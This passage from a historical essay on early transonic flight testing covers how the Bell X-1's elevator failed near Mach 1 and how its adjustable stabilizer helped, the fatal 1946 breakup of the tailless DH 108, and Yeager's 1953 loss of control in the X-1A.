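The team was more careful after changing the aircraft. Yeager had found that the stabilizer motor, at one degree a second, was too slow for good control, so mechanics installed a faster one. Young gives its speed as three degrees a second, but Drake and colleagues, who had a recording of the movement, give two. On 3 October Yeager used it at an indicated Mach 0.82, overshot the setting he wanted by half a degree, and threw the aircraft into about −4 g. The engine lost pressure and he shut it down, then reset the stabilizer and carried on. The new motor was meant to make faster flight safer, but it introduced a new hazard.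 Yeager discovered this at a speed he already knew, since he went no faster that day than he had on 12 September. Williams would have repeated the whole series of tests after such a change.

During the weekend before the flight of 14 October, Yeager broke two ribs in a riding accident. He saw a civilian doctor because he feared that an Army doctor would ground him, and he told only Jack Ridley, the project engineer. Because of the injury, he needed a piece of broomstick to close the cabin door. The B-29 released the X-1 at a lower airspeed than he wanted, and it began to stall before he lit the engine. Neither the injury nor the slow release led to further trouble, but not all the men deciding whether to fly knew that the pilot was hurt.

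### Nine flights compared with the plans

Yeager's nine powered flights took 46 days. The Army's draft had allowed about 30 flights and nine months, though for a wider range of tests. With Williams's increments, passing Mach 1 would have taken 56 successful flights. At least three of Yeager's nine would not have counted as successful by Young's definition, because important equipment failed on 29 August, 4 September and 10 September.

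The difference in step size was much smaller than the difference in the number of flights. Yeager raised the X-1's top speed from Mach 0.828 to 1.06 in about seven steps:

(1.06 − 0.828) ÷ 7 = 0.033

That is close to the 0.03 in Williams's examples. The Army saved time mainly by making one or two flights at each speed instead of eight, although its last two steps were also about twice as large as his. It learned less as a result. Drake and colleagues wrote that the programme investigated in detail only where this was immediately necessary for safe and rapid progress. Beeler explained the trim changes months after Yeager had flown through them.

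The NACA also took some large steps when it flew its own X-1. According to Wade, its first eight powered flights went no faster than about Mach 0.84, and the next three reached Mach 0.925, 0.943 and 1.065. Herbert Hoover flew the last of these, the NACA's first flight past Mach 1. His step of about 0.12 was twice Yeager's largest, and his aircraft had a thicker wing, but he already had data from Yeager's flights at the speeds in between.

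## How the X-1 lost its elevator and what the adjustable stabilizer did

On 10 October 1947, at 40,000 feet and an indicated Mach 0.94, Yeager pulled back on the X-1's control column and almost nothing happened. Four days later he flew the same aircraft, with the same tail, past Mach 1. The NACA had asked for a movable stabilizer nearly three years earlier so that the pilot could use it instead of the elevator to control the nose, but Yeager probably did not move it as he passed Mach 1. The popular account says that he did, and that Jack Ridley saved the programme by suggesting it.

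### How a shock wave disabled the elevator

The elevator made up only a fifth of the X-1's horizontal tail, 5.2 square feet out of 26. At low speed its effect was much larger than its share of the area, because moving it changed the pressure over the whole tail. An elevator of this size has about 55 percent of the effect of tilting the whole tail through the same angle, according to the standard theory of thin surfaces in subsonic air.

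Yeager described how the X-1 lost elevator control in an interview with the Academy of Achievement. At about Mach 0.88, a shock wave formed on the thickest part of the tail. It moved back as the aircraft went faster and reached the elevator's hinge at Mach 0.94. His instrument read low, and the true Mach numbers were about 0.92 and just under 1.

With the shock wave at the hinge and supersonic air in front of it, moving the elevator changed the pressure only on the elevator itself. In simple supersonic theory, moving the elevator has 20 percent of the effect of tilting the whole tail, the same as the elevator's share of the tail's area. The NACA measured a larger loss of effect, probably because the elevator lay in slow, disturbed air behind the shock wave.

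Tilting the whole horizontal tail still worked because it directly changed the pressure over all 26 square feet, without needing a pressure change to travel forward from the elevator hinge.

The shock wave and the aircraft's increased stability both made the X-1 harder to control in pitch. Drake, Carden and Clagett (1951), in *Analysis of Longitudinal Stability and Trim of the Bell X-1 Airplane*, calculated that changing the lift coefficient by a given amount took about twenty times as much elevator movement at Mach 1.0 as at Mach 0.75. Relative to the stabilizer, the elevator was about one-fifth as effective at the higher speed. The aircraft was also about three times as stable, which made its nose harder to raise or lower.

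Much of the extra stability came from a change in the air behind the wing. A wing pushes air downwards, and the tail flies in that air. When the nose rises, the wing normally pushes the air down more steeply, so the tail's angle to the air increases by less than the nose has risen. At Mach 0.80, the tail's angle increased by only 0.41 degrees for each degree the nose rose. At Mach 0.925 it increased by 1.19 degrees:

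1.19 ÷ 0.41 = 2.9

For the same movement of the nose, the tail therefore pushed back nearly three times as hard, and still about twice as hard at Mach 1.0. This made the weak elevator even less effective, but it also helped keep the X-1 steady when Yeager could not control its pitch.

### A remedy from 1944

John Stack and Robert Gilruth proposed the remedy at a conference at Langley on 13 and 14 December 1944, where the Army and the NACA were working out Bell's first specifications. According to Young, they asked for the thin tail and the adjustable stabilizer, with the tail high on the fin, out of the disturbed air behind the wing. The pilot would still have enough control to slow down safely if shock waves upset the wing.

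Bell built what they asked for. Compressed nitrogen drove a motor that turned a screw, which tilted the stabilizer through a range of 15 degrees at one degree a second. In the U.S. Air Force report, Robert Stanley and Roy Sandstrom of Bell wrote that they had made the stabilizer quickly adjustable to deal with large trim changes. Using it as the main control is a slightly different purpose, because the pilot has to move it often and accurately instead of setting it and leaving it alone for a while.

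The X-1's stabilizer was poorly suited to that. Bell had allowed for it to move at up to three degrees a second, but the faster motor had already made Yeager overshoot on 3 October, and the aircraft lurched to −4 g. During the climb on 8 October, the stabilizer again moved so quickly that it briefly pushed the aircraft into negative acceleration. Drake and colleagues report that Yeager found the new stabilizer speed satisfactory once he was used to it.

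Of the three requests, only the adjustable stabilizer still gave the pilot some control after the shock wave on the tail had reached the elevator hinge. The thin tail could at most delay the wave, and the high position did nothing to stop it.

### When Yeager lost control

When the elevator failed, the X-1 kept flying in the same direction with its nose at the same angle. Yeager shut down the engine, dumped the remaining fuel and glided down. The inside of his windshield then frosted over, and Richard Frost of Bell, flying beside him, had to talk him down to the lake bed. Yeager was worried about the next flight because aerodynamicists had predicted that the nose would pitch up or down at the speed of sound, and he now had no elevator to correct it.

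Sources give different dates for the X-1's loss of elevator control. In his memoir, Yeager puts it on 8 October, at Mach 0.94. He recalls that Colonel Albert Boyd flew out to Muroc and said they seemed to have "reached the end of the line", and that everyone but Ridley appeared to agree. *The History of Chuck Yeager* also gives 8 October, but at Mach 0.925. Young prefers 10 October because three documents from the time point to it: Yeager's flight report, a message to headquarters drafted by Ridley, and a letter Yeager wrote that night to his friend Clarence Anderson. These are better evidence than a memoir published decades later. The mistake is understandable, because on 8 October Yeager had already found that he could not stall the aircraft with the control column fully back.

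The date affects whether Yeager could have tried the stabilizer near Mach 1 before his record flight on 14 October. In the Academy of Achievement interview, he describes going back up to Mach 0.94, tilting the stabilizer by about one degree and pulling about 3 g. He could have made this test on 10 October if he lost the elevator on 8 October, but if he lost it on 10 October, he had no flight left for the test before the record attempt.

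His letter to Anderson is strong evidence against a separate test flight. On the night of 10 October he wrote that he was sure the stabilizer was "very effective", but that he had never moved it at so high a Mach number. In the interview he was probably remembering the checks he made during the climb on 14 October.

### The flight of 14 October

Ridley thought Yeager could manage without the elevator by moving the stabilizer very slightly. They ground-tested the system on the afternoon of 10 October and settled on movements of a quarter to a third of a degree. Ridley warned him that it might "feel ragged to you up there" but said it would keep him flying.

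These were delicate movements for such a fast motor. The overshoot of 3 October had been half a degree, twice Ridley's smallest correction. At two degrees a second, a quarter of a degree took:

0.25 ÷ 2 = 0.125 seconds

At the rate Young gives, three degrees a second, it took even less time, so Yeager could only tap the switch and see what the aircraft did.

On 14 October he tried the stabilizer during the climb at indicated Mach numbers of 0.83, 0.88 and 0.92, and reported that it was very effective. *The History of Chuck Yeager* says an indicated 0.92 could mean a true Mach 0.94 or 0.95. The last check was therefore well below the true Mach 0.997 he had reached on the flight when the elevator failed.

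He then levelled out at about 42,000 feet and lit a third chamber. According to Young, Yeager's report gives no sign that he used the stabilizer again as he accelerated. The report might have left it out, but he may not have needed the stabilizer if the elevator was working again. In AVweb's *Transcript of the Tower Tape on October 14, 1947*, Yeager asks Ridley to make a note: "Elevator effectiveness regained." An editor's comment places this at an indicated Mach 0.96.

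If the instrument's error was the same as on 10 October, that was a true Mach number of about 1.02. By then the shock wave had probably moved off the back of the tail, leaving the elevator in smoother supersonic air. Yeager had already reached Mach 0.997 on 10 October, so he crossed only about Mach 0.02 of new range with a weak elevator.

The stabilizer was still essential to the decision to fly. Yeager recalled telling Ridley that he would not go past Mach 0.94 without an elevator, and the stabilizer gave him another way to control the nose. Its setting at the start of a fast run also mattered, even if the pilot did not change it during the run.

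The NACA found this in its own X-1. In the NACA conference papers, Hubert Drake describes two level runs at 41,000 feet with different stabilizer settings. On the first, the pilot had to keep raising the elevator to hold the nose up, until the elevator reached its stop at Mach 0.93. The nose still tended to drop, and the pilot ended the powered run at a slightly higher speed. On the next flight, with a new stabilizer setting, the elevator almost reached its stop at Mach 0.98. The trim then changed in the nose-up direction, and the aircraft went on past Mach 1.

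These were probably the flights on which the NACA's aircraft jumped from Mach 0.943 to 1.065. If so, the step was that large because the stabilizer setting had been limiting the aircraft's speed, and with a better setting little prevented it from going supersonic.

### How much control was left

NACA pilots later measured the effectiveness of the elevator and stabilizer at the speeds where each was weakest. At Mach 0.99, one pilot moved the elevator from fully up through three-quarters of its travel. The aircraft's acceleration changed by only about 0.7 g, and he thought its attitude had not changed. The elevator had been eight times as effective at a lower speed.

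On another flight at Mach 0.99, the pilot tilted the stabilizer and found that it had about 35 percent of its effect at Mach 0.82. He was moving the elevator the opposite way at the time, so this figure may be slightly low. Drake also found that the elevator lost about 75 percent of its effectiveness relative to the stabilizer between Mach 0.78 and 0.99. Combining the two gives a rough estimate of how much effect the elevator had left:

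0.35 × 0.25 = about 9 percent

The starting speeds differ slightly, but the result fits the pilot's impression that the elevator did almost nothing. The stabilizer had also weakened, losing nearly two-thirds of its effect, but the pilot could still use it near Mach 1.

The 1951 analysis by Drake and colleagues shows how little the elevator could do at about 40,000 feet:

| Mach number | Elevator movement needed to change the lift coefficient by 0.1 |
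|---|---|
| 0.70 | 1 degree |
| 1.00 | 21 degrees |
| 1.05 | 13 degrees |

At Mach 1.0 the pilot would have needed nearly all of the elevator's travel, about 23 degrees from top to bottom, to change the lift coefficient by 0.1. At a dynamic pressure of 275 pounds per square foot, that change amounts to about 3,600 pounds of lift, or 0.36 g for a 10,000-pound aircraft. In actual pull-ups the elevator worked somewhat better than these calculations suggest. A pilot in level flight would also have noticed less of a change, because the wing needed only half the lift coefficient at Mach 1.0 that it needed at Mach 0.7.

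The elevator's recovery created a small hazard as the X-1 slowed down. Near Mach 0.99, the elevator had so little effect that a pilot could hold it at the wrong angle without noticing. When he slowed to about Mach 0.97, it began to work again and jolted the aircraft by about 0.7 g. This happened every time an X-1 slowed through that range. Hartley Soulé had warned of trouble while slowing down, though this jolt was mild at 41,000 feet.

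In a turn between Mach 1.01 and 1.05, Drake found no dead spot in the elevator's response. Pilots still had to pull hard, though, and the force needed for each additional g peaked at about 73 pounds at Mach 0.99 and then fell.

### The movable tail in fighters

An X-1 pilot could get by with a switch and tiny corrections because he only had to fly fairly straight for a minute or two. A fighter pilot has to turn hard and at once, so at transonic speeds he needs to move the whole tail with his control column, which usually requires powered controls.

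The NACA soon shared its measurements with aircraft makers. Engineers from most of the large American manufacturers attended the Muroc conference of May 1948, where Drake presented his results. They included H. A. Storms of North American Aviation, which built the F-86. Later versions of the F-86 had an all-moving stabilizer, while the Soviet MiG-15, its main opponent in the Korean War, did not.

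Yeager compared the F-86 with the MiG-15 when he tested a MiG on Okinawa. According to Young, he always maintained that the F-86's tail was a major reason for its success against the MiG, and that the movable tail was one of the X-1 programme's most important discoveries. *The History of Chuck Yeager* describes him diving a fighter, evidently the MiG, almost vertically to its limit of Mach 0.98, although he knew he would lose elevator control.

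His claim about combat is plausible, since a pilot who can still raise the aircraft's nose at high speed has a clear advantage over one who cannot. But pilot skill and other factors also affected how many aircraft each side lost. "Discovery" is also too strong a word, as the NACA was testing an all-moving tail in flight by early 1945. The X-1 did show how badly an ordinary elevator failed near Mach 1, and that a tilting stabilizer still worked there. North American's engineers had those results by May 1948, so the results probably had some influence on the F-86, but this does not prove that the company changed the tail because of them.

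### The same steps with a fixed tail

The flight of 10 October would probably have ended in much the same way if Bell had given the X-1 a fixed stabilizer. Yeager recovered by shutting down the engine and slowing to a speed at which the elevator worked, not by using the stabilizer. The aircraft's own stability kept it steady as it slowed. He could discover the failure and survive because he was flying roughly level in thin air, with an engine he could turn off.

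A dive would have been far more dangerous. Drake pointed out that the pilot would have had no way to slow down and too little elevator control to pull out. Even with an adjustable stabilizer, he would have risked a violent pull-out. Early in 1948 an X-1 pilot had a mild version of this problem. His engine was malfunctioning, so he dived on three chambers to gain speed. When he tried to recover at about 36,000 feet and Mach 1.2, the elevator added only about 0.8 g. In the NACA papers, Harold Goodman reports that the recovery seemed too slow to the pilot, so he used the stabilizer to finish it.

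If the X-1 had had a fixed tail, mechanics might have reset its angle on the ground between flights after 10 October. The NACA's two runs suggest that a good setting could have taken the X-1 through Mach 1. But the engineers would have had to find that setting by trial and error, and the pilot could not have corrected a bad one in the air.

They would also have had little reason to expect the elevator to recover, since it had weakened as the speed rose. Walter Williams's plan would have measured the decline more accurately and probably given an earlier warning, but all its measurements up to Mach 0.98 would still have shown the elevator getting weaker. A cautious team with a fixed tail would probably have stopped just below Mach 1 and concluded that the X-1 needed a new tail, even though the elevator would have started working again about Mach 0.02 faster.

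## The DH 108 breakup of September 1946

On 27 September 1946 Geoffrey de Havilland Jr, the company's chief test pilot and its founder's son, dived the second DH 108 over the Thames Estuary. At about Mach 0.875 it pitched violently and lost both wings. The DH 108 had no horizontal tail, so he had no adjustable stabilizer as a backup control. A year later Yeager flew the X-1 through the same Mach number at high altitude and reported only light buffeting and a heavy right wing.

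### A half-size airliner

De Havilland built the DH 108 to test, at half scale, a layout for the jet airliner that became the Comet. All-Aero's *de Havilland DH 108 Swallow* (2024) describes the airliner first proposed as a tailless, swept-wing aircraft of 75,000 pounds. In the autumn of 1945 the company took two fuselages from its Vampire jet fighter production line and gave them new metal wings, swept back 43 degrees on the first aircraft and 45 on the second. The first was ready within seven months.

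The pilot controlled both pitch and roll with elevons, hinged surfaces on the rear edge of the wing that serve as both elevators and ailerons. They were only a short distance behind the centre of gravity, so they had little leverage. This limited the use of flaps, and therefore the aircraft's maximum take-off and landing weights. According to All-Aero, the company decided after a few weeks of flying that a tailless airliner would be uneconomical. The US Air Force historian Marshall Michel, in *A deadly Swallow*, puts the decision earlier, in 1945. In either case, the DH 108 soon lost its original purpose and became mainly a high-speed research aircraft.

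The first prototype could reach only about 280 mph. Wind-tunnel tests had led the Royal Aircraft Establishment to warn that it might drop a wing at low speed and go completely out of control, so de Havilland added anti-spin parachutes at the wingtips. The early flights showed no such trouble. The second prototype, with a more powerful engine, first flew in late August 1946. The company meant to use it to measure pressures over the wing and performance at high speed.

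### Five weeks from first flight to breakup

The second aircraft appeared at an air show on 13 September, then began a concentrated programme of increased speeds, according to All-Aero. The company did not intend to exceed Mach 0.87 without power-boosted controls. All-Aero also lists powered controls among the aircraft's features, which is hard to reconcile with this limit. De Havilland reached Mach 0.87 without difficulty, though All-Aero does not give the height.

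By then the company had noticed that the aircraft could beat the world speed record of 616 mph, which a Gloster Meteor had recently set. It planned to fly the DH 108 over the official course on the south coast, partly because the timing equipment there would measure its speed precisely. In the Press Association's *Plane's Explosion*, a report from the weekend of the accident, the company said de Havilland had flown level at speeds "considerably in excess of the world record" during the previous fortnight.

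On 26 September he reached 637 mph in level flight at 9,000 feet. The speed of sound at that height is about 737 mph in a standard atmosphere, so his Mach number was:

637 ÷ 737 = 0.86

The company had planned the steps to some extent. It had set a limit and drawn up a series of dives to test the aircraft's handling, first at high equivalent airspeed (the speed at sea level that would produce the same dynamic pressure), then at high Mach number, and finally at both together. This order would have left the most dangerous combination until last. But All-Aero mentions no fixed increments and no requirement for engineers to study data from one flight before the next. It is also unclear how many of the dives de Havilland had made by 27 September.

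### The last flight

He took off from Hatfield, north of London, at 5.26 pm for a final practice before the record attempt. The air seemed smooth. According to a page compiled by users of the Aviation Safety Network, the plan was a shallow dive from 10,000 feet to Mach 0.87, followed by a level run at up to 650 mph. Thirteen minutes after take-off, people on the ground saw the aircraft near Gravesend, heading for the estuary. It broke up and fell into the mud of Egypt Bay.

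Accounts differ on the details:

| Source | Height | Speed or Mach number |
|---|---|---|
| Thunder and Lightnings' *Test Flying Memorial* | 5,000 feet | 654 mph |
| This Day in Aviation | Near 5,000 feet | 658 mph, Mach 0.88 |
| Aviation Safety Network | 8,000 feet | Not given |
| *First UK Supersonic Pilot* | Not given | Near Mach 0.9 |

At 5,000 feet in a standard atmosphere, 654 mph is Mach 0.874. This agrees with a NASA report, quoted by This Day in Aviation, which describes a "violently divergent" pitching oscillation at Mach 0.875. In a divergent oscillation, each swing is larger than the last. The most likely combination is therefore Mach 0.875 at 5,000 feet, though the height is less certain than the Mach number.

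De Havilland's body washed ashore ten days later. He had a broken neck and a fractured skull, apparently from hitting the canopy, and had not pulled the ring of his parachute.

### Gusts, elevons and the wind tunnel

Searchers recovered most of the wreckage, including the engine, and legible film from a camera that had photographed the instruments. On 7 October the company announced that the engine had not caused the accident. Two weeks later John Wilmot, the Minister of Supply, told Parliament that the cause was still unknown but that low-speed trials with another DH 108 would continue. Hansard's *De Havilland Aircraft Accident* also records that Ernest Millington, a member of Parliament, asked whether radio-controlled aircraft could do such experiments instead. Wilmot said he would need notice of such a technical question, although his ministry had already ordered the pilotless models.

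The wreckage showed that the wings had failed under downward loads, the right wing first. The manufacturer's report, as the Aviation Safety Network quotes it, linked this to high-speed wind tunnel results. At high Mach numbers the elevons lost their effect on pitch, and at still higher ones their effect reversed, so pulling back to raise the nose would have pushed it further down. The nose also tended to drop, and the aircraft became less stable. The report concluded that the aircraft could have ended up "nosing over into negative incidence without the possibility of recovery", meaning that the air would strike the wings from above and force them down.

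Investigators thought a gust might have started this. According to All-Aero, they calculated that a horizontal gust of only 15 mph would raise the Mach number at once from 0.87 to 0.89, where the tunnel tests showed the aircraft to be in a very dangerous condition. The arithmetic is right, since the speed of sound at 5,000 feet is about 748 mph:

15 ÷ 748 = 0.02

Michel writes of a "freak" gust, but All-Aero describes the gust as very moderate and of a type common at low altitude. If All-Aero is right, the company could not treat Mach 0.87 as a safe limit near the ground, because ordinary rough air would eventually push the aircraft past it.

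### Over three times the load at a lower Mach number

The X-1 went much faster than the DH 108, but in far thinner air. With standard air pressures in the formula for dynamic pressure, the two flights compare as follows, in pounds per square foot:

- DH 108 at Mach 0.875 and 5,000 feet: 0.7 × 1,761 × 0.875² = 944
- X-1 at Mach 1.06 and 43,000 feet: 0.7 × 339 × 1.06² = 267

The DH 108 therefore met about three and a half times the X-1's dynamic pressure, though at a lower Mach number. If it broke up at 8,000 feet instead, the dynamic pressure was about 840 pounds per square foot, still more than three times the X-1's.

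The difference in g was greater still, because the DH 108 had a large wing for its weight. All-Aero gives an area of 328 square feet and, for the third prototype, a maximum weight of 8,960 pounds. Suppose that a sudden pitching movement changed the lift coefficient by 0.1 on each aircraft. The change in load would be:

- DH 108: 0.1 × 944 × 328 ÷ 8,960 = 3.5 g
- X-1, at 10,000 pounds: 0.1 × 267 × 130 ÷ 10,000 = 0.35 g

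The same disturbance would have jolted the DH 108 ten times as hard. The X-1 was also exceptionally strong, built to withstand 18 g, while de Havilland had based the DH 108 on a fighter's fuselage.

### The oscillation that Derry and Brown found

In November 1946 the company and the ministry met to plan a third DH 108. They wanted an ejection seat, and left room for a horizontal tail in case they decided to add one. The aircraft flew without the tail in July 1947. It had a stronger structure and a lower pilot's seat, and about five months later the company added power boost to the pitch control.

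While preparing this aircraft for an attempt on the speed record over a 100-kilometre circuit, the de Havilland test pilot John Derry found what All-Aero considers the true cause of the 1946 accident. When its Mach number and indicated airspeed were both high, the DH 108 began to pitch up and down too quickly for a pilot to control. At about Mach 0.88 near sea level, the swings could grow large enough in less than a second to break the wings.

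The lack of a tail probably contributed. When an aircraft's nose swings up or down, the air resists the movement of a tail far behind the centre of gravity, which helps to damp the swing. The DH 108 had to rely on its wing and fuselage for damping.

Derry's record attempt on 12 April 1948 suggests that the company had learned to be cautious about rough air. It had decided not to start before 4.30 in the afternoon. At 5.00 Derry found the air very bumpy, so the team waited another hour and sent John Cunningham, the company's new chief test pilot, to check conditions in a Vampire. Derry then averaged 605 mph, at one point flying at 635 mph at a height of only 500 feet.

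Eric Brown, who had been due to fly the M.52, set out in 1949 to learn what had happened to de Havilland. He began in the third aircraft at 35,000 feet, worked up to dives from 45,000, and reached Mach 0.985 without encountering the oscillation. It occurred only when he repeated the test at about 4,000 feet and Mach 0.88. He recalled that the ride was smooth, "then suddenly it all went to pieces". Instruments recorded swings between +4 and −3 g, three times a second. Brown eased back both the control column and the throttle, as he had practised, and the motion stopped.

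He thought being short had helped save him, because his head did not hit the canopy, whereas de Havilland was over six feet tall. In an interview with HistoryNet, he credited his survival as a test pilot even more to meticulous preparation.

High dynamic pressure alone did not produce the oscillation, and neither did a high Mach number:

| Flight | Height in feet | Mach number | Dynamic pressure (pounds per square foot) | Result |
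|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second DH 108, 26 September 1946 | 9,000 | 0.86 | 790 | No trouble reported |
| Second DH 108, 27 September 1946 | 5,000 | 0.875 | 940 | Broke up |
| Third DH 108, level flight | 35,000 | 0.88 | 270 | Held this speed easily |
| Third DH 108, Derry's record | 500 | 0.84 | 1,020 | Flew safely |
| Third DH 108, Brown in 1949 | 4,000 | 0.88 | 990 | Violent oscillation |

Derry's aircraft, the third DH 108, withstood a higher dynamic pressure than de Havilland's at a Mach number only 0.035 lower. The comparison is imperfect because Derry's aircraft was stronger and had boosted controls. But Brown encountered the oscillation in the same aircraft as Derry, at a higher Mach number and a slightly lower dynamic pressure.

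The oscillation and the gust are compatible explanations. Brown associated the pitching with bumpy air, so a gust could have raised the Mach number and also started the pitching. The physical evidence cannot distinguish between them, because downward loads could have broken the wings in a single plunge or on the downward half of an oscillation, and either movement could have thrown the pilot's head against the canopy.

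### What de Havilland's engineers knew beforehand

The earliest warning came from Waldemar Voigt, whom Michel describes as the chief designer of Germany's tailless Messerschmitt Me 163 rocket fighter. According to Michel, de Havilland's engineers interviewed Voigt in the summer of 1945, and he told them that tailless aircraft were prone to violent, uncontrollable changes in pitch, especially near the speed of sound. Michel thinks the company went on with the DH 108 out of "bloody-mindedness". That seems harsh, since a research aircraft is a reasonable way to study a known problem, but Voigt's warning was a good reason to begin the fast flights at high altitude.

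The company's limit of Mach 0.87 shows that it expected the controls to become harder to manage above that speed. An earlier flight on the day of the accident had met gusts.

It is less clear whether the company had the wind-tunnel results on elevon reversal before the flight. Its report used them after the accident, but the quoted part does not give the date of the tests. If they came before the flight, the company sent its pilot to within about Mach 0.02 of a danger it had measured. The official investigation file for 1946–47 might settle this, and the National Archives' *Accident to DH 108 Swallow aircraft* lists it as open to readers at Kew.

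The divergent oscillation seems to have been unexpected. Derry identified it about a year and a half after the accident, and Brown's measurements came later still.

### Derry's dives past Mach 1

Derry took the third DH 108 faster in the summer of 1948, this time at high altitude. Its engine could not push it much beyond Mach 0.85 in level flight at 45,000 feet, so he had to dive. Over several flights he raised the Mach number from 0.91 to 0.95. On 6 September he planned to measure pressures up to a maximum of 0.96. (Michel and *First UK Supersonic Pilot* date the flight to 9 September.)

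In All-Aero's account, Derry was diving at about 30 degrees when a very small movement of the elevons made the nose drop suddenly. He tried twice more to steepen the dive, and each time the nose dropped more violently. The third time, the aircraft went past the vertical. He tried to pull out, but the Mach number rose through 0.97 and the control column became too heavy to hold with both hands. The dive steepened and the aircraft passed Mach 1. Closing the throttle did not slow it below the speed of sound. As a last resort he extended the trim flap, a small surface under the wing normally used for landing, and the nose slowly rose. He levelled out at 23,000 feet and Mach 0.94.

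TIME's *Science* gave the public a milder account, reporting that Derry had reached Mach 1.1 and that, apart from heavy controls, "nothing really unpleasant happened". Michel gives Mach 1.05, but adds that the data recorder had failed.

The company then planned a slower approach to Mach 1. On 1 March 1949 Derry lost control again, at Mach 0.99, and the trim flap had no effect. The aircraft rolled into a vertical dive and exceeded Mach 1 before the controls began to work again in denser air. The engineers realised that the flap had probably not saved him in September 1948 either, and that denser air had probably increased the drag and slowed the aircraft to a Mach number at which he could control it.

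Derry had worked up to Mach 0.95 in small steps, but once the nose dropped in the September dive, the aircraft accelerated to Mach 1 without his intending it. He survived because he had enough height. The dive took 22,000 feet, more than twice the altitude at which de Havilland had begun his last dive.

### The two crashes of 1950

The Royal Aircraft Establishment took over both surviving aircraft, and a pilot died flying each of them. On 15 February 1950 the third DH 108 crashed in Buckinghamshire with Squadron Leader Stuart Muller-Rowland on board. All-Aero attributes the crash to a lack of oxygen and says the aircraft did not break up. This Day in Aviation says that the left wing came off and that Muller-Rowland, like de Havilland, broke his neck in violent oscillations. Michel suggests that he passed out because the oxygen system failed, and that the aircraft broke up in the resulting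 dive.

Michel's sequence fits most of the evidence, but the cause remains uncertain. The National Archives holds a separate file on the official investigation, *DH 108, VW 120*.

The first prototype crashed on 1 May 1950 after entering a spin during stalling tests. Squadron Leader George Genders could not recover from the spin and bailed out too low for his parachute to open in time. Only the third aircraft was designed to have an ejection seat, although Michel blames the failure of one. The accident, in which shock waves played no part, was closer to the low-speed loss of control that the Royal Aircraft Establishment had warned about before the first flight and that early tests had seemed to rule out.

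### Whether smaller steps would have helped

De Havilland had already reached Mach 0.87, and his last step added perhaps 0.005, a sixth of one of Walter Williams's increments. Halving the steps would have made no practical difference, because a moderate gust could change the Mach number by four times as much.

Brown's experience also suggests that flying slightly slower might have given little warning. His ride went from smooth to violent with almost nothing in between. If the nose completes three up-and-down cycles a second, it reverses direction six times a second. With invented figures, a first swing of half a g that doubled at each reversal would reach 8 g after four reversals, in two-thirds of a second. Brown stopped the motion, but he knew what to expect, had rehearsed his response and was flying a stronger aircraft.

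Steps in altitude would have been more useful. De Havilland could have held Mach 0.87 and come down in stages, much as the Army's draft for the X-1 later proposed:

| Height in feet | Dynamic pressure at Mach 0.87 (pounds per square foot) |
|---|---|
| 35,000 | 265 |
| 25,000 | 415 |
| 15,000 | 635 |
| 5,000 | 935 |

At each height he could have briefly moved the elevons and let the aircraft settle, as NACA pilots later did with the Skystreak's elevator. If the motion took longer to die away at each lower height, the engineers could have stopped the tests before it began to grow. They would have needed to measure how long it took, because a pilot might not notice a gradual loss of damping while the ride was still smooth.

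This would have worked only if the damping faded gradually. Some evidence for that comes from the Northrop X-4, a small American jet that also had no horizontal tail. According to NASA, X-4 pilots in flights from late 1950 met a pitching oscillation that grew more severe as they approached Mach 0.88. But the X-4 was a different aircraft, and its pilots saw the trend as speed rose, not as height fell.

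A staged descent would therefore probably have given de Havilland's engineers a better chance of finding the danger than smaller steps in speed at low altitude. There was little time for one, because the record attempt required the aircraft to fly fast and low within weeks of its first flight. Even after a staged descent, the engineers would have had to set the speed limit near the ground at least Mach 0.02 below the Mach number at which trouble first appeared, to allow for an ordinary gust.

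## What happened when the same methods went past Mach 2

By late 1953 rocket aircraft at Edwards, formerly Muroc, could fly at about twice the speed of sound. The Air Force had the X-1A, a longer X-1 with a fuel pump and more fuel, and was preparing the swept-wing Bell X-2, designed for Mach 3. Pilots still raised the speed from one flight to the next while engineers studied the records. Both aircraft went out of control in much the same way, and the X-2's pilot died.

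### Four flights in three weeks

On 20 November 1953 the NACA pilot Scott Crossfield took the Navy's D-558-II Skyrocket to Mach 2.005 in a shallow dive, the first flight at twice the speed of sound. Charles Yeager and Jack Ridley wanted the record for the Air Force by the fiftieth anniversary of the Wright brothers' first powered flight, four weeks later. They called their plan "Operation NACA Weep".

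| Date (1953) | Mach number | Increase | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 November | 1.15 | | Familiarisation flight |
| 2 December | 1.5 | 0.35 | Very heavy control forces |
| 8 December | 1.9 | 0.4 | Heavy control forces again |
| 12 December | 2.44 | 0.54 | Loss of control |

The first three speeds come from *Wild Ride in the Bell X-1A*, a page on Yeager's website that cites his flight reports. NASA's *Yeager's Mach 2.44 Flight in the X-1A* confirms the last. The speed rose by an average of Mach 0.43 per flight, about thirteen times Yeager's average step in 1947. Larger steps were easier to justify at these speeds because the air over the whole wing was supersonic and the shock waves no longer moved back and forth across it. But after the third flight, Bell's engineers warned Yeager that the X-1A might "go divergent" above Mach 2.3. He flew again four days later, on a flight path meant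 to reach the highest possible speed.

Yeager levelled out at about 76,000 feet, accelerated to Mach 2.44 and shut down the engine. The aircraft swayed from side to side twice, then began to roll to the right, and full aileron and opposite rudder had no effect. After eight to ten rolls it stopped upside down for about half a second. Then it rolled left at what he estimated was more than one turn a second. The load twice reached 8 g, and his helmet cracked the canopy. He recognised an inverted spin at about 33,000 feet and regained control at 25,000.

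*December 12, 1953*, an Air Force history page, puts the fast run at 74,700 feet, so Yeager fell just under 50,000 feet. *Wild Ride in the Bell X-1A* says the fall took 70 seconds. *Mach 2.44 Flight in the X-1A* says he fell 51,000 feet in 51 seconds, but the starting and finishing heights it gives are 55,000 feet apart, so the 70-second figure is more credible.

"Those guys were so right!" Yeager said over the radio on the way down, apparently meaning Bell's engineers. He also said that he would have left the aircraft if it had had an ejection seat. The thin air probably helped to save him. At 74,700 feet the standard air pressure is about 75 pounds per square foot, so the dynamic pressure was:

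0.7 × 75 × 2.44² = about 310 pounds per square foot

That is a third of what the DH 108 underwent when it broke up. Inspectors found the cracked canopy and two damaged instruments, but no structural damage.

### Inertia coupling

NASA attributes the loss of control to a decrease in directional stability, which allowed inertia coupling. Directional stability is the tendency of the nose to swing back into line with the airflow after a sideways disturbance, and the vertical fin provides most of it.

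In inertia coupling, a fast roll turns into violent yaw (a sideways swing of the nose) and pitch. The X-1A had short wings and carried most of its weight in a long fuselage, like a rod with a weight at each end. If such a rod spins around a line slightly out of alignment with it, the ends tend to fly outwards. In an aircraft, air pushing on the tail brings the fuselage back into line. If the aircraft rolls too fast for this force to correct it, the nose swings further and further out.

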